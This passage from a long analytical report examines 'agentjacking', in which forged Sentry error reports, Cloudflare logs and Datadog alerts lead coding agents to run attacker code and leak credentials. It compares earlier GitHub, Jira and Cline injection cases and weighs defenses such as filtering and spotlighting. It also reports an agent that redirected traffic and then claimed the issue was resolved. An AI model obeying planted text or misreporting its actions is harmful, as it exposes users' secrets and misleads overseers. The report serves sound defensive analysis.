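Sources differ on what the 85% success rate covers. Callahan gives it as the rate against Claude Code and treats the executions at real organisations as a separate result. Infosecurity Magazine applies it to the most popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. The Hacker News writes that Tenet tested more than 100 organisations and achieved an 85% success rate. The blog post *A Fake Error Report Has an 85% Chance of Hijacking Your Claude Code* names only one agent in its title, but its text says that 85% of attempts succeeded across more than 100 instances of three agents.

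The Hacker News version is hard to reconcile with how the attack works, because Tenet could not see its failures. If the package never contacted its server, Tenet couldn't tell whether an agent had read the report and refused, the company had no agent, or the developer was away. A smaller problem is that an 85% success rate across exactly 100 organisations would mean 85 executions, and Tenet reports more than 100, though 120 organisations would give 102.

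The 85% most likely comes from runs that Tenet set up itself, where it could watch an agent decline. If Tenet had instead divided the executions by all the organisations that received a fake report, 85% of those organisations must have connected an agent to Sentry, let it run commands and asked it about the errors during the test, which is very hard to believe. It is less clear whether Tenet's runs used Claude Code alone or all three agents, but three seems more likely because Infosecurity Magazine and The Hacker News both describe several agents in their coverage of the research.

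The number of runs does not appear in the reports by The Hacker News, Hackread, HEAL Security or Callahan. Without it, nobody can say how precise the 85% is. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that fit reasonably well with a result. One standard method, the Wilson interval, calculates its two ends from the observed rate p and the number of runs n:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

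The 95% confidence interval is about 64% to 95% if Tenet succeeded in 17 of 20 runs, and about 77% to 91% if it succeeded in 85 of 100. A result of 11 successes in 13 runs would also round to 85%. These intervals are valid only if the runs were independent and Tenet did not pick its best fake report after seeing the results.

The same four reports omit the model versions and the permission settings, which could matter more than the number of runs. If an agent runs in a mode that skips approval prompts, the result depends only on whether the model obeys the report. If the agent has to ask first, the result also depends on who answers the prompt, and a researcher who wants to see what the package does will probably approve it. A combined success rate can also hide differences between products. Rates of 95%, 95% and 65% would average 85%, which would mislead a developer using the third product.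 Hyrax writes that the 85% "held across all three", but gives no separate rates.

### From an exposed key to a theft

Even a precise success rate would cover only one step of the attack. The table covers every step for the 2,388 organisations, but all its shares are invented except Tenet's 85%.

| Step | Share that passes | Organisations left |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry accepts a stranger's report | (starting point) | 2,388 |
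| The organisation has connected an agent to Sentry | 40% (invented) | 955 |
| The agent may run commands | 50% (invented) | 478 |
| Someone asks it to fix the errors while the fake one is in the list | 60% (invented) | 287 |
| The agent follows the planted instruction | 85% (Tenet) | 244 |
| Nothing blocks the command or the theft | 75% (invented) | 183 |

On these numbers, about 8% of the exposed organisations, or 183, would lose something. If only 10% had connected an agent to Sentry, the number would fall to 46. Replacing the 85% success rate with 64% or 95%, the ends of the interval for 20 runs, would give 138 or 204. The share of companies that have connected an agent to Sentry is less certain than the success rate.

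Tenet's field test could have helped here, because it went through most of these steps with real companies, but the published figures don't include the number of organisations that received a fake report. If Tenet sent one to all 2,388, and each execution came from a different organisation, roughly 4% ran its code. If it sent them to 200, about half did. The first result would suggest a real but fairly narrow danger. The second would give most teams reason to disconnect their agents immediately.

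### Whether the organisations had agreed

"Controlled" in Tenet's phrase "controlled testing" seems to refer to the package, not to a laboratory or a group of volunteers. Tenet's account gives little support for one online commentator's description of the organisations as "consenting". Tenet describes its finding as how easily agents can be hijacked "in the wild", which would be an odd way to describe a test on volunteers. According to VPN Central, Tenet says it labelled its traffic as responsible disclosure and collected limited metadata instead of stealing secrets. If the companies had agreed to the test, Tenet would presumably have said so, because their consent would have been a better defense than either of those measures.

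At least one company seems to have received the test without knowing what it was. *Emerging threats*, a post by the document software company Nutrient, describes forged Sentry alerts that appeared in its error-monitoring channel on June 3, the day Tenet reported its findings to Sentry. An engineer found one, about 16 hours old, that recommended a diagnostic package he had never heard of and couldn't find in a web search. He asked his coding agent about the command, and the agent flagged the package as suspicious and told him not to run it. Nutrient's security team then analyzed the package without running it, reported it to npm and contacted Sentry.

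The package's messages to its server carried a label with Tenet's name and the words "ResponsibleDisclosure". Nutrient called the label fake, a sensible assumption because an attacker could easily have written it. OSV's *MAL-2026-5563* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities and malicious packages, describes a related package that used the same server and label, and also calls the label fake.

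But HEAL Security reports almost the same wording on Tenet's test traffic. Nutrient's alerts also arrived six days before Tenet published, when few outsiders could have known there was a test to imitate. So the package was probably Tenet's, although neither Tenet nor Nutrient appears to have confirmed it.

If so, Nutrient probably had not agreed to take part. Its chief technical officer and information security officer wrote the post, and they should have known about any agreement. The package also took more than Tenet's description suggests. It reported only whether credential files existed on the disk and how large they were, which matches Tenet's account. But Nutrient and OSV both found that it sent the developer's environment variables in full, including any passwords and keys. It also sent recent commit messages, the notes that developers write when they save changes to their code.

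This data is hard to describe as limited metadata. Tenet may have used a package that collected less in other tests, or it may have deleted the values as they arrived. Even if it deleted them, the secrets would still have left the machine. Nutrient advises anyone who ran the package to assume their environment variables have leaked and to replace the credentials.

The two analyses also help assess the count of more than 100 agents. According to OSV, the package looked for environment variables associated with Claude Code, Cursor and other assistants. Such a variable means an assistant was probably installed, but a person could still have typed the command. The package also recorded the command line of the program that launched it, which is better evidence of whether an agent ran it, and Tenet may have used this to exclude runs started by people.

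The count could also be too low. By the time Nutrient investigated, npm had replaced a related package with a harmless placeholder, so an agent that obeyed a report naming that package would no longer have run Tenet's code. Callahan adds that Sentry turned on its filter during the research.

There is a decent argument for testing on real companies, because a laboratory test can't show how developers have set up their agents, and developers who expect a fake report will look for it. Still, a company's management can give permission without warning its developers. Socket, a software package security company, says that in 2021 Alex Birsan got his own packages into Apple, Microsoft and dozens of other companies. He had permission from all of them, through public bug bounty programs (standing offers to pay for reported flaws) or private agreements, and asked others not to try such tests without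 it. The same Socket article quotes a comment that it is "pretty irresponsible" to use public npm and send real environment variables.

Birsan's approach would have been harder to follow with startups and people working alone, who rarely run bug bounty programs. That would be a reason to leave them out of the test rather than run code on their machines without asking, which is worse if the code sent their passwords to a stranger. The Hacker News, Hackread and HEAL Security all repeated that the testing was controlled, but none raised the question of consent.

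### How the claims grew

Most of the changes in later reports are small, but they tend to make the attack look bigger. CPO Magazine writes that over 100 agents "including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor" were vulnerable, which suggests that Tenet tested a hundred different products. It also reports successful attacks at "Fortune 500 companies", but Tenet's summary mentions only one. Hyrax presents the figures as new research that extends an earlier disclosure "with confirmed scale". The Hacker News had reported nearly all of them by June 12, so a reader of both could easily mistake one set of tests for two.

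The most misleading change is in an article by Tech Jacks Solutions, which calls the research "an active exploit campaign" tracked through June 21. That phrase suggests criminal attacks, but the article's figures are Tenet's and come from what the article calls controlled testing.

Some of the apparent confirmation of these figures is repetition from a single source. VPN Central cites a note from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, for the 2,388 organisations and the 85%, but the note attributes the 2,388 to Tenet and describes no tests by the alliance. Callahan writes that the alliance "formally classified" agentjacking as a systemic weakness of MCP, but "formally" is too strong, because the alliance's notes on the subject are labelled as written with AI assistance and not officially reviewed.

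### Criminal use

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no confirmed public case of criminals using the Sentry route, although attackers have hijacked AI agents in other ways. Nutrient believed it had caught a real attacker, and this would be the first known case if the package turns out not to be Tenet's.

The lack of reports is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. A company that discovers a stolen cloud key may never connect it with an error report that an agent read weeks earlier. But the fake report can stay in Sentry after the attack, and an investigator who looks there may find it. Nutrient published scanning tools that other companies can use to search for the package and its traces. A company that gets a match has probably found Tenet's test, but it should still replace its credentials.

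## Earlier and later attacks through text that outsiders can write

Tenet introduced agentjacking as "a new class of attack". It seems to be the first attack to hijack a coding agent through Sentry, but if it differs from earlier attacks only in where the text is hidden, it is a new example of an old class. In the year or so before Tenet's report, researchers had documented at least four cases in which an agent read text written by a stranger and then acted against the interests of the person it was working for. One of these probably led to a real attack.

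### Issues and tickets that leaked private data

The closest early match is a test from May 2025, described in *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) by Invariant Labs, a company that sells security tools for agents. Anyone with a GitHub account can file an issue, usually a bug report or a request, on a public repository. The company's researchers made a demonstration account with one public repository and several private ones, and planted an issue in the public one. They then asked Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop application, to look at the open issues through GitHub's official MCP server. The agent read the planted issue, fetched information from the private repositories and published it in a proposed code change that anyone could read. The leaked information included the account holder's salary and plans to move to South America.

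This earlier attack shared much of Tenet's scenario, including the routine request about open issues and the server that correctly returns a stranger's text. Invariant Labs pointed out that the problem arises "even with fully trusted tools" and that GitHub couldn't solve it alone by changing its server. Invariant Labs, which like Tenet sold software that checks what an agent does as it works, recommended using such software.

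However, the agent had less power than in Tenet's test. Invariant's attack used the agent's access to GitHub and did not run a program on the user's computer. Claude Desktop also asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, though Invariant observed that many users allow them all. The attack harmed nobody because the account existed only for the demonstration. Invariant mentions no fix by GitHub, which fits its view that GitHub couldn't provide a complete one.

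The programmer Simon Willison had already named this pattern the "lethal trifecta" in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, his note on Invariant's research. The term describes an agent that has access to private data, reads malicious instructions and can send data out. Tenet's attack on Sentry users meets all three conditions. The developer's keys are the private data, the fake report supplies the instructions, and the laptop's internet connection lets the agent send the keys out.

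Next, in June 2025, the security company Cato Networks demonstrated a proof-of-concept attack on Atlassian, whose Jira software many companies use to track work. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks* (2025), an outsider could submit a support ticket with planted instructions, which an AI connected through Atlassian's new MCP server might follow.

Six weeks later, Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* showed a similar attack on a coding agent. Many companies automatically copy support emails into Jira, where developers pick them up, so an outsider can create a ticket just by emailing the company's support address. Marina Simakov, who wrote the post, connected Cursor to Jira and asked it for help with a planted ticket. In her first test, Cursor found an access token in the code repository and leaked it. In the second, it searched elsewhere on the computer and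 found dummy AWS credentials she had put there. It could read them even though she had turned on the External-File Protection setting.

Cursor refused several of Simakov's attempts before others succeeded, so its model had some resistance. The attack also depended on auto-run, a mode in which Cursor acts without asking. Simakov writes that she turned auto-run off as a precaution for the last step of the second test. Cursor still prepared to send the credentials to an outside address, and only an approval prompt kept it from sending them.

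Ten months before Tenet's report, Simakov's ticket had also disguised instructions to a coding agent as part of a software error. Willison noted in *When a Jira Ticket Can Steal Your Secrets* that the ticket presented its planted text as an exception value, one of the details that software records when it fails. He called the attack a "classic" case of his trifecta.

Cursor answered Simakov within three days, on June 30, 2025. It called the problem "a known issue" and said that MCP servers connected to untrusted data were a serious risk to users. It told users to review each server before installing it and to use only servers that access trusted content. It also suggested a feature that hides sensitive files from the agent. Simakov's timeline lists no change to the product.

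Developers who strictly followed Cursor's advice would have to give up some of the most useful MCP servers. GitHub issues, support tickets and Sentry reports can all contain text from strangers, and reading them is a large part of what developers want from an MCP connection.

### Agents that start when a stranger writes

In the demonstrations by Invariant and Simakov, the agent did nothing until a person asked it for help. Some projects have removed that step by letting an agent start whenever somebody opens an issue. Cline, an open-source AI coding tool with about five million installs, did this in December 2025, when its maintainers added an agent running on Claude to sort and answer new issues in its GitHub repository.

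Security researcher Adnan Khan explains in *Clinejection* (2026) that anyone with a GitHub account could trigger this agent, which could run commands. The agent wasn't authorized to publish new versions of Cline, but it shared storage with the automated process that was. Khan found that an intruder could move from the agent to that process and steal the publishing keys.

Khan reported the problem on January 1, 2026 and tried several more times to reach the company. After five weeks without a proper answer, he published his findings on February 9. Cline removed the agent the same day, and on February 11 it told him that it had replaced all its publishing keys, but it had deleted the wrong one. On February 17 somebody used the key that still worked to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool, which also installed OpenClaw, another AI agent, on the computers of people who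 updated. The bad version stayed up for about eight hours, according to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*.

This caused harm, but it could have been much worse, because the same access would have let a thief collect passwords from every machine that updated. Cline told Khan that the extra installation was the only change and that its own program was identical to the previous version. The security vendor grith titled its blog post *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines*, but Cline's messages to Khan include no figure to check that number against.

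A planted issue probably gave the intruder the key, though SafeDep writes that nobody has publicly confirmed the exact method. Khan saw signs of tampering in Cline's release process from January 31 to February 3, before he had published anything, and calls the triage agent "the most obvious path". Another investigation, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, concludes that the attacker found Khan's test material before he was ready to release it and used the triage agent to steal the keys. If a planted issue was the cause, this was a real attack of the kind that Invariant had demonstrated nine months earlier.

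Even so, the people who studied the incident didn't consider the technique new. Khan writes that the individual components "are not new", and that Aikido Security had already publicly described the same mistake in how projects set up such agents. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) finds the attack notable for how it combined well-understood weaknesses.

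In April 2026 another researcher, Aonan Guan, working with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, showed that the problem went well beyond one careless project. They attacked three agents that work inside GitHub Actions, GitHub's system for running automated jobs: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that an outsider could plant instructions in an issue, a comment or the title of a proposed code change and get the agents to reveal credentials. The Anthropic and Google agents could start automatically, but somebody had to assign the planted issue to Copilot.

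All three companies confirmed the findings and paid Guan's team bounties of $100 (Anthropic), $1,337 (Google) and $500 (GitHub). Anthropic rated the problem critical but only blocked one of the commands available to its agent and updated its documentation. Google added cautionary instructions to Gemini's prompt but didn't change its tools. GitHub called the problem a known architectural limitation. Guan told SecurityWeek that the attack on Anthropic's agent should still work in principle with different text, though he hadn't attempted a full bypass after the fix.

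Anthropic told Guan that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", according to his post, which ThreatCluster reproduces. That is a problem for a tool meant to review code that other people submit. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that none of the companies published an advisory or assigned a CVE number. People running older versions might therefore never learn that they should update.

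Guan expected the same attack to work on any agent that reads untrusted input and has access to tools and secrets, including Slack bots, Jira agents and email agents. "The injection surface changes, but the pattern is the same," he said. He didn't mention error trackers, but a coding agent connected to Sentry fits his description, and Tenet published its findings eight weeks later.

### Ghostjacking

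On August 9, 2026, Sternberg, Poran and Bobrov presented Ghostjacking, Tenet's extension of its attack to other services, at DEF CON in Las Vegas. The talk's title began "Your WAF Blocked Us, That Was The Exploit" (Callahan, 2026, *Agentjacking at DEF CON 34*), which refers to Tenet's attack through Cloudflare's web application firewall (WAF).

When Cloudflare's firewall blocks a request, it can record the request's text word for word. An outsider can therefore put text into a company's security log by sending a request that the firewall will block, without an account or even a public key. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* describes a demonstration in which a Cursor agent could read the log and change the company's Cloudflare settings. When the agent reviewed the blocked requests, it altered the records that direct the company's web and email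 traffic so that an attacker could receive both. SecurityWeek adds that the agent then reported the issue as resolved.

Tenet says the attack also worked 9 times out of 10 against Claude Code running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 model. If that means ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 60% to 98%. Even 60% would be alarming, since one success could give an attacker a company's email.

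The number of companies at risk is much less clear. Tenet found at least 48 organisations with a Cloudflare set-up that might be susceptible, including six confirmed Fortune 500 companies. Infosecurity Magazine's report opens by saying that half of the Fortune 500 are vulnerable, probably based on its later figures that 42% of them use Cloudflare and 48% use Datadog. But a company that uses Cloudflare is vulnerable to this attack only if it has also connected an agent that can read the log and change the settings.

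Tenet also says that its attack succeeded on Cloudflare's recommended set-up. The coverage doesn't make clear whether Cloudflare recommends only the firewall rule that produces the log entry, or also an agent that can redirect a company's traffic. Recommending the rule is ordinary security advice, but if Cloudflare also recommends giving an agent that power, it deserves much of the blame.

The Datadog attack is much closer to the Sentry one. Like Sentry, Datadog evidently accepts data from anyone with a public key. It gives websites these keys for sending in data from visitors' browsers, and Tenet found more than 2,700 of them in public. An outsider can use one to plant a false alert. In Tenet's test, an engineer asked Claude Code to check for errors, and it read the alert and ran the researchers' program, which took secrets and cloud credentials.

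In Tenet's new attack on Sentry, the stranger's planted fix reached the coding agent through Seer, Sentry's AI. Cursor asked Sentry about an error, received the fix as part of Seer's analysis, and ran the command. In the June version, a very careful agent might have noticed that the advice was inside an error report. In the new attack, Cursor received the advice as Seer's finding, with nothing to show that a stranger had suggested it.

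Like Tenet, Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security noticed this danger. His poster at the same conference, *I'll just call you*, describes agents that sorted issues and proposed changes in one of Google's public repositories. An outsider could get them to post comments containing text the outsider chose. Lisichkin concedes that this looks almost boring at first. It becomes more serious if another agent with greater privileges reads the comment and trusts it because a colleague's agent wrote it.

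The talk also suggested that such attacks may become easier. According to SecurityWeek, Tenet used one AI session to work out an attack for a second session to carry out, with memory switched off so that neither had information about the other. An attacker who can delegate the trial and error to a model needs less skill and patience than Simakov did a year earlier.

Nobody appears to have used Ghostjacking in a real attack. PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* (2026) describes all the reported attacks as controlled laboratory tests. Testing in a laboratory avoids the consent problem raised by Tenet's earlier work, but the nine-in-ten figure therefore can't be used to estimate how often the attack would succeed against agents as real companies have configured them.

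Tenet notified Cloudflare, Datadog and Sentry in June, and none of them appears to have replied in public. Tenet says that everything was "where fixable, fixed before this talk", and that what remains is "a design reality the platforms acknowledge cannot be closed at their end". This is consistent with Sentry's reported answer in June, but it would be useful to hear it from the platforms themselves. Cloudflare could presumably also say which permissions it thinks an agent should have, and Datadog could comment on its exposed keys.

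The only repair the coverage identifies is Anthropic's fix to Claude Desktop. Before the fix, a planted document could make the app send data out even with its network sandbox on. This was an ordinary bug, because the sandbox was supposed to block the transfer. The Cloudflare, Datadog and Sentry attacks did not require a safeguard to fail.

### What was new in June 2026

The table sets the main cases side by side.

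| Case | Who could write the text | What the agent could do | Real harm | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub issue, May 2025 (Invariant Labs) | Anyone with a GitHub account | Read private repositories and publish their contents | None; demonstration account | No fix reported |
| Support ticket, August 2025 (Zenity Labs) | Anyone who could email the support desk | Read secrets on the developer's machine and send them out | None; researcher's own set-up | Cursor gave advice; no fix reported |
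| Cline, February 2026 (Khan) | Anyone with a GitHub account | Run commands and, indirectly, reach the publishing keys | Unauthorised release, probably through this route | Cline removed the agent and eventually revoked the right key |
| GitHub Actions, April 2026 (SecurityWeek) | People who could post issues, comments or proposed changes | Run commands and reveal credentials | None reported | Partial fixes by Anthropic and Google; GitHub called it a known limitation |
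| Sentry, June 2026 (Tenet Security) | Anyone with the public key | Run code on the developer's machine | No confirmed criminal use; Tenet's test code ran at real organisations | Sentry filtered one string |
| Cloudflare log, August 2026 (SC Media) | Anyone whose request the firewall blocked | Redirect web and email traffic | None; laboratory test | No specific fix reported |
| Datadog alert, August 2026 (SC Media) | Anyone with an exposed key | Run code and take credentials | None; laboratory test | No specific fix reported |
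| Sentry's Seer, August 2026 (SC Media) | Anyone with the public key | Pass a planted fix to a coding agent, which ran it | None; laboratory test | No specific fix reported |

The comparison doesn't support the claim that agentjacking is a new class of attack. In every row, an agent treats a stranger's text as guidance and acts on it with somebody else's permissions, as Greshake and colleagues described in 2023. Running code on a developer's laptop is more dangerous than leaking a private repository, but Khan and Guan had already shown that planted text could make agents run commands. Infosecurity Magazine compared the Sentry attack to indirect prompt injection in its first report, but it would have been more accurate to call the attack an example of it.

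Shortly after announcing a new class of attack, Tenet Security writes that "the innovation is not a novel exploit" and that what matters is how easily, and on what scale, an attacker can hijack agents. The claim about ease and scale is better than the claim of novelty, and a good part of it holds up.

The public key gives attackers a new way in. Invariant's attack requires a target with a public repository. Simakov's requires a company that turns support emails into tickets and lets its developers' agents read them. The Sentry attack works on companies without either, as long as their website contains a key and a developer has connected an agent to Sentry. A company that keeps all its code private might reasonably have thought that strangers couldn't write to anything its agents read.

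The attack also takes little effort, though in this it differs from earlier attacks only in degree. The intruder in the Cline attack probably had to get from the triage agent to the release process before reaching anything valuable, while the Sentry attack runs one command on a machine that may already hold credentials. But Simakov's attack was about as direct, and most people would find it easier to send an email than a false error report.

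Tenet's strongest claim to novelty is its test on real organisations. Invariant used a demonstration account, Simakov used dummy credentials for her second test, and Khan tried his attack on a copy of Cline's repository. Their results showed what could happen to an agent the researcher had set up, so a sceptic could reply that working developers would be more careful. The Cline release was some evidence against that, but it concerned one project. Tenet's count of more than 100 agents is much better evidence, despite the doubts about what it covers.

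The companies' position is harder to defend because this class of attack was not new. Cursor had called the problem known in June 2025, and by April 2026 Anthropic had paid Guan for finding a version of it. Sentry has more of an excuse, because the four earlier cases concerned other companies' products. Still, its MCP server does much the same job as GitHub's, and Invariant had shown a year earlier that a stranger could hijack an agent using GitHub's server by writing an issue.

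## Could Sentry filter out or label fake reports?

Sentry reportedly called the problem "technically not defensible". It could have meant that it can't tell a fake report from a real one, or that it has no way to keep a fake one from fooling an agent. These claims differ because Sentry handles each report twice, first when a stranger sends it and again when the MCP server passes it to an agent.

### Blocking suspicious text

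The filter that Sentry turned on by June 12 blocks one string, which apparently came from Tenet's test. It stops anyone who copies the test unchanged, which was worth doing in the days after publication. It is also unlikely to block real crash reports, since they would rarely contain that string.

A string filter won't stop an attacker who rewrites the text. The filter compares characters, but a model responds to what the text means, and there are countless ways to recommend a program in English. Ordinary attacks are slightly easier to filter because an exploit for a particular bug often has to contain particular bytes, whereas a planted instruction only has to make sense to the model.

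A broader filter would look for anything resembling a command or an instruction, but real reports are full of both. If a program fails while running a command, a useful report includes the command. The filter would cause even more trouble for companies that build AI products, because their error reports may include the prompts their software sends to a model, and those prompts are instructions. Sentry lists Anthropic, Cursor and Replit, which all build AI products, among its users.

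Sentry could use a classifier instead of a list of phrases. StackOne, which sells its own connection between agents and Sentry, says its scanner checks every Sentry response for prompt injection with 88.7% accuracy. StackOne doesn't explain the figure, but it could mean that the scanner catches 88.7% of fakes and wrongly flags 11.3% of real reports. In that case, if a project received 10,000 reports and one was fake, the scanner would flag about 1,130 real ones and have about a one-in-nine chance of missing the fake. If the scanner's mistakes were independent, an attacker who sent ten differently worded fakes would have about a 70% chance of getting at least one through.

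False alarms would do less damage if Sentry scanned reports on their way to the agent, as StackOne does, rather than as they arrived. Sentry could then withhold a flagged report from the agent but leave it in the list for people, whereas a scanner at the earlier stage might throw away a report that a developer needed. The false alarms would still be annoying, because with five real issues, as in the online shop, the scanner would wrongly flag at least one in about 45% of sessions.

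Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured this trade-off with AgentDojo, their set of tests in which agents handle tasks such as email and banking while reading planted instructions. Adding an injection detector to an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o cut the success rate of attacks from about 58% to 8%. But the share of tasks the agent completed when nobody was attacking it also fell, from about 69% to 41%. Detectors have probably improved since then, though Sentry's error reports would be unusually difficult to screen.

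Customers can also set their own filters. Releasebot's *Sentry Release Notes* (2026) lists an October update that lets them filter by country, along with a restriction that lets customers change custom filters only if their plan includes the feature. A shop that sells only in Norway could use the country filter to remove some clutter, but an attacker could get past it by renting a server in Norway.

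### Limiting who can send reports

Sentry offers the option to block a sender's network address, which works reasonably well against someone who floods a project with junk, because that person has to keep sending. Agentjacking may need only one report, which arrives before anyone has a reason to block its sender. The shop also can't accept reports only from addresses it knows, because its customers could be anywhere.

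Replacing the key protects the shop only briefly at best, because the new key has to go into the website's code, where the attacker can read it just as easily. Replacing it is harder for phone apps, because old copies keep using the old key until people update them, and revoking that key cuts off their crash reports. Sentry recommends building apps that can receive a new key without an update, but says this "may not always be practical".

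A company could hide the key by having browsers send reports to its own server, which would add the key and forward them to Sentry. The attacker would then send the fake report to that server instead. The company could limit how many reports it forwards, but it would be no better than Sentry at telling whether a crash really happened.

Splitting up the projects is more promising. Sentry already advises customers to create separate projects, each with its own key, for an application's browser code and its server code. Only the browser project's key has to be public, and a stranger can't use it to send reports to the server project. A company could let its agents read only the server project and have people handle the browser project's reports, but the agents could then no longer help with errors like the shop's broken checkout page.

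Even the server's project could contain text from strangers. If the server crashes while processing something a customer typed, the report may include that text. The report would be genuine, with a valid key and a real crash behind it, but it could still contain a planted instruction. Sentry is therefore right about the intake, and its case is stronger than reported. It can't prove that a report from a browser is genuine, and even if it could, the text still wouldn't be safe for an agent to follow.

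### Changing what the agent receives

Even if Sentry doesn't know who sent a report, its MCP server could separate the sender's text from information Sentry produced itself, such as how often the error has occurred, and label each in its replies. Sentry wouldn't have to judge whether the sender's text was malicious, so rewording it wouldn't help an attacker get around the separation.

The server could also remove the formatting that made Tenet's fake look like Sentry's advice. Websites do something similar when a visitor posts code in a comment, converting the special characters so that the browser displays the code instead of running it. *Security*, Sentry's February 2026 document about the MCP server, lists this kind of conversion among the protections for user input. Doing the same for text that goes to an agent would make some error messages uglier, but it needn't delete any text. A model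 might still mistake a plain sentence for official advice, but that should be less likely without the formatting.

The same document has a section on prompt injection, written at least three months before Tenet contacted Sentry. The protections it describes mostly check what goes into the server, such as whether a web address in a request belongs to Sentry. None of them cover the text that the server returns. The document also states that the server's tools don't execute commands supplied by users. That was true in Tenet's test as well, but the agent ran the command with a different tool.

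On March 13, 2026, an automated audit by Snyk (2026) rated a Sentry add-on for agents as a medium risk because the add-on fetched issue text that outsiders could have written and used it to decide what to do next. Sentry may never have seen the audit, but the audit shows that a routine check could identify the danger before Tenet's report.

Another option is to send the agent less data. Redpanda's *Sentry Managed MCP Server* (2026) describes the company's own server for Sentry data, which leaves out details of the user and the web request. Redpanda does this for privacy, but it also gives attackers fewer places to put text. The server still passes on the exact text of tags, the short labels attached to a report. Any such server also has to include the error message to be much use for debugging.

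None of this would require Sentry to change how it accepts error reports. Sentry reportedly advised using middleware, and in the README for its public code repository, it describes its own MCP server as "middleware to the upstream Sentry API". If middleware is the right place for a defense, Sentry could put one in that server.

Labeling is harder when the text comes from Seer, Sentry's AI agent. In Tenet's August demonstration, Seer passed on a fake fix, so Sentry's own software had written the text that reached Cursor. Sentry could add a warning that the finding drew on a report from an unverified sender, but nearly every Seer analysis would need the same warning, and people tend to ignore a warning they see every time. Flagging any command that Seer had copied from the report would be more useful. A simple comparison of the two texts would catch exact copies, but not commands that Seer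 had rephrased.

### How well marking works

Marking untrusted text takes little work. MongoDB, which makes a widely used database, has a ticket called *Missing untrusted data wrapper* about tools in its own MCP server that sent text to the model without marking it as untrusted. One of these tools reads logs, which, like error reports, can contain text written by strangers. The team thought the task was simple, and the ticket is listed as low severity and fixed. It contains no evidence on whether the marking stops attacks.

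The idea goes back to Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft, who called it "spotlighting" in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). They tried three versions:

- **Delimiting** puts a marker before and after the untrusted text and tells the model not to obey anything between them. The markers should be unpredictable, or an attacker could write a fake end marker and continue as if the untrusted part were over.
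- **Datamarking** puts a special character between the words, so that every part of the untrusted text carries the mark.
- **Encoding** converts the text into a code that the model can decode but that looks nothing like ordinary instructions. This works only if the model is good enough to read the code reliably.

In Microsoft's tests on GPT models, spotlighting reduced the success rate of attacks from over 50% to under 2%. If Sentry could achieve a similar reduction by changing its server's output, the description "not defensible" would be wrong.

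Later results are less encouraging. Debenedetti and colleagues tested delimiting in AgentDojo, where it reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o only from about 58% to 42%. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses, including spotlighting, against attackers who could adapt to each one. The attackers got past most of the defenses more than 90% of the time. Many of those defenses had looked nearly perfect in their original tests, which mostly used fixed attacks not designed to get around them.

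The adaptive test is probably the better guide to what a determined attacker could do, because anyone can open a Sentry account, connect an agent to it and keep trying fake reports until one works. Sending the same crude text to thousands of companies is more like the fixed attacks, and marking might stop a good share of those attempts.

Telling agents to ignore untrusted data reportedly didn't stop Tenet's attack, but those agents had no reliable way to tell which data was untrusted. If untrusted data were marked, agents could at least tell which data the instruction covered. How much weight a model gives to a mark also depends on its training.

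Nobody appears to have published a test that sends the same fake reports through Sentry's current server and through a version that marks the sender's text and removes its formatting, then counts how often agents run the command. Estimates based on existing results vary widely. If marking reduced Tenet's 85% success rate by the same proportion as delimiting did in AgentDojo, the attack would still work about 61% of the time. With a reduction like Microsoft's, it would work less than 4% of the time.

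Marking might also help when the model is unsure whether to trust a report. When the agent asks for approval to run a command, it could tell the developer that the sender of the report suggested it, instead of saying that Sentry recommended it. The developer would then be much more likely to question the command.

### What Sentry has changed since June

Apart from the one-string filter, there is no public sign that Sentry has changed its MCP server to deal with the attack. The server's README did not mention marking text from senders in October. Releasebot lists two updates to the server in the second half of that month, which gave agents better search tools and helped them see which events Sentry had dropped and why. Neither update concerned untrusted text. Sentry's *Documentation Changelog* (2026) records no relevant change in the middle of September.

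These records don't cover the whole period since June, and Sentry could have changed the server's output without announcing it. But Tenet has publicly criticized Sentry for declining to fix the root cause, so Sentry would have had good reason to mention a fix.

Sentry could also warn customers in its documentation that an agent might act on a false report, which would take a couple of sentences. Its page on the public key still had no such warning in October, and the setup page for the MCP server had none in May, before the disclosure.

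Sentry is encouraging customers to use agents with less supervision. Although it assumes a human in the loop in its README, it also advertises "Fixes that start themselves". It describes how the company Factory uses agents to investigate errors and suggest fixes "without a human opening a browser". Someone may well review a fix before it goes live, but by then the agent could already have run a planted command.

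Sentry's claim holds only when Sentry receives reports, because it can't prove that a report is genuine. When its MCP server returns the text of a report, Sentry can avoid presenting a stranger's words as its own. That probably wouldn't stop every attack, but Sentry could measure how many it would stop by testing a modified copy of the server on a few test accounts.

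## Can models learn to ignore planted instructions?

Marking text as untrusted helps only if the agent's model acts on the mark, and Tenet Security doubts that models will do so reliably. In its tests, agents ran its code even when their prompts told them to ignore untrusted data. Infosecurity Magazine mentions this result briefly, and Vaughan lists prompts among the defenses that did not catch the attack. Neither reports the wording of the warning, the number of runs, or how often the attack succeeded with and without the warning.

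The published result shows only that a warning can fail. The most important question is how much the warning lowered the attack's success rate. If it cut Tenet's 85% to 30%, companies would have an inexpensive partial defense, even though agents would still sometimes run the code, but if the rate stayed at 85%, the warning was useless. Even the limited result matters, because Google responded to Guan's attack in April by adding cautionary instructions to Gemini's prompt.

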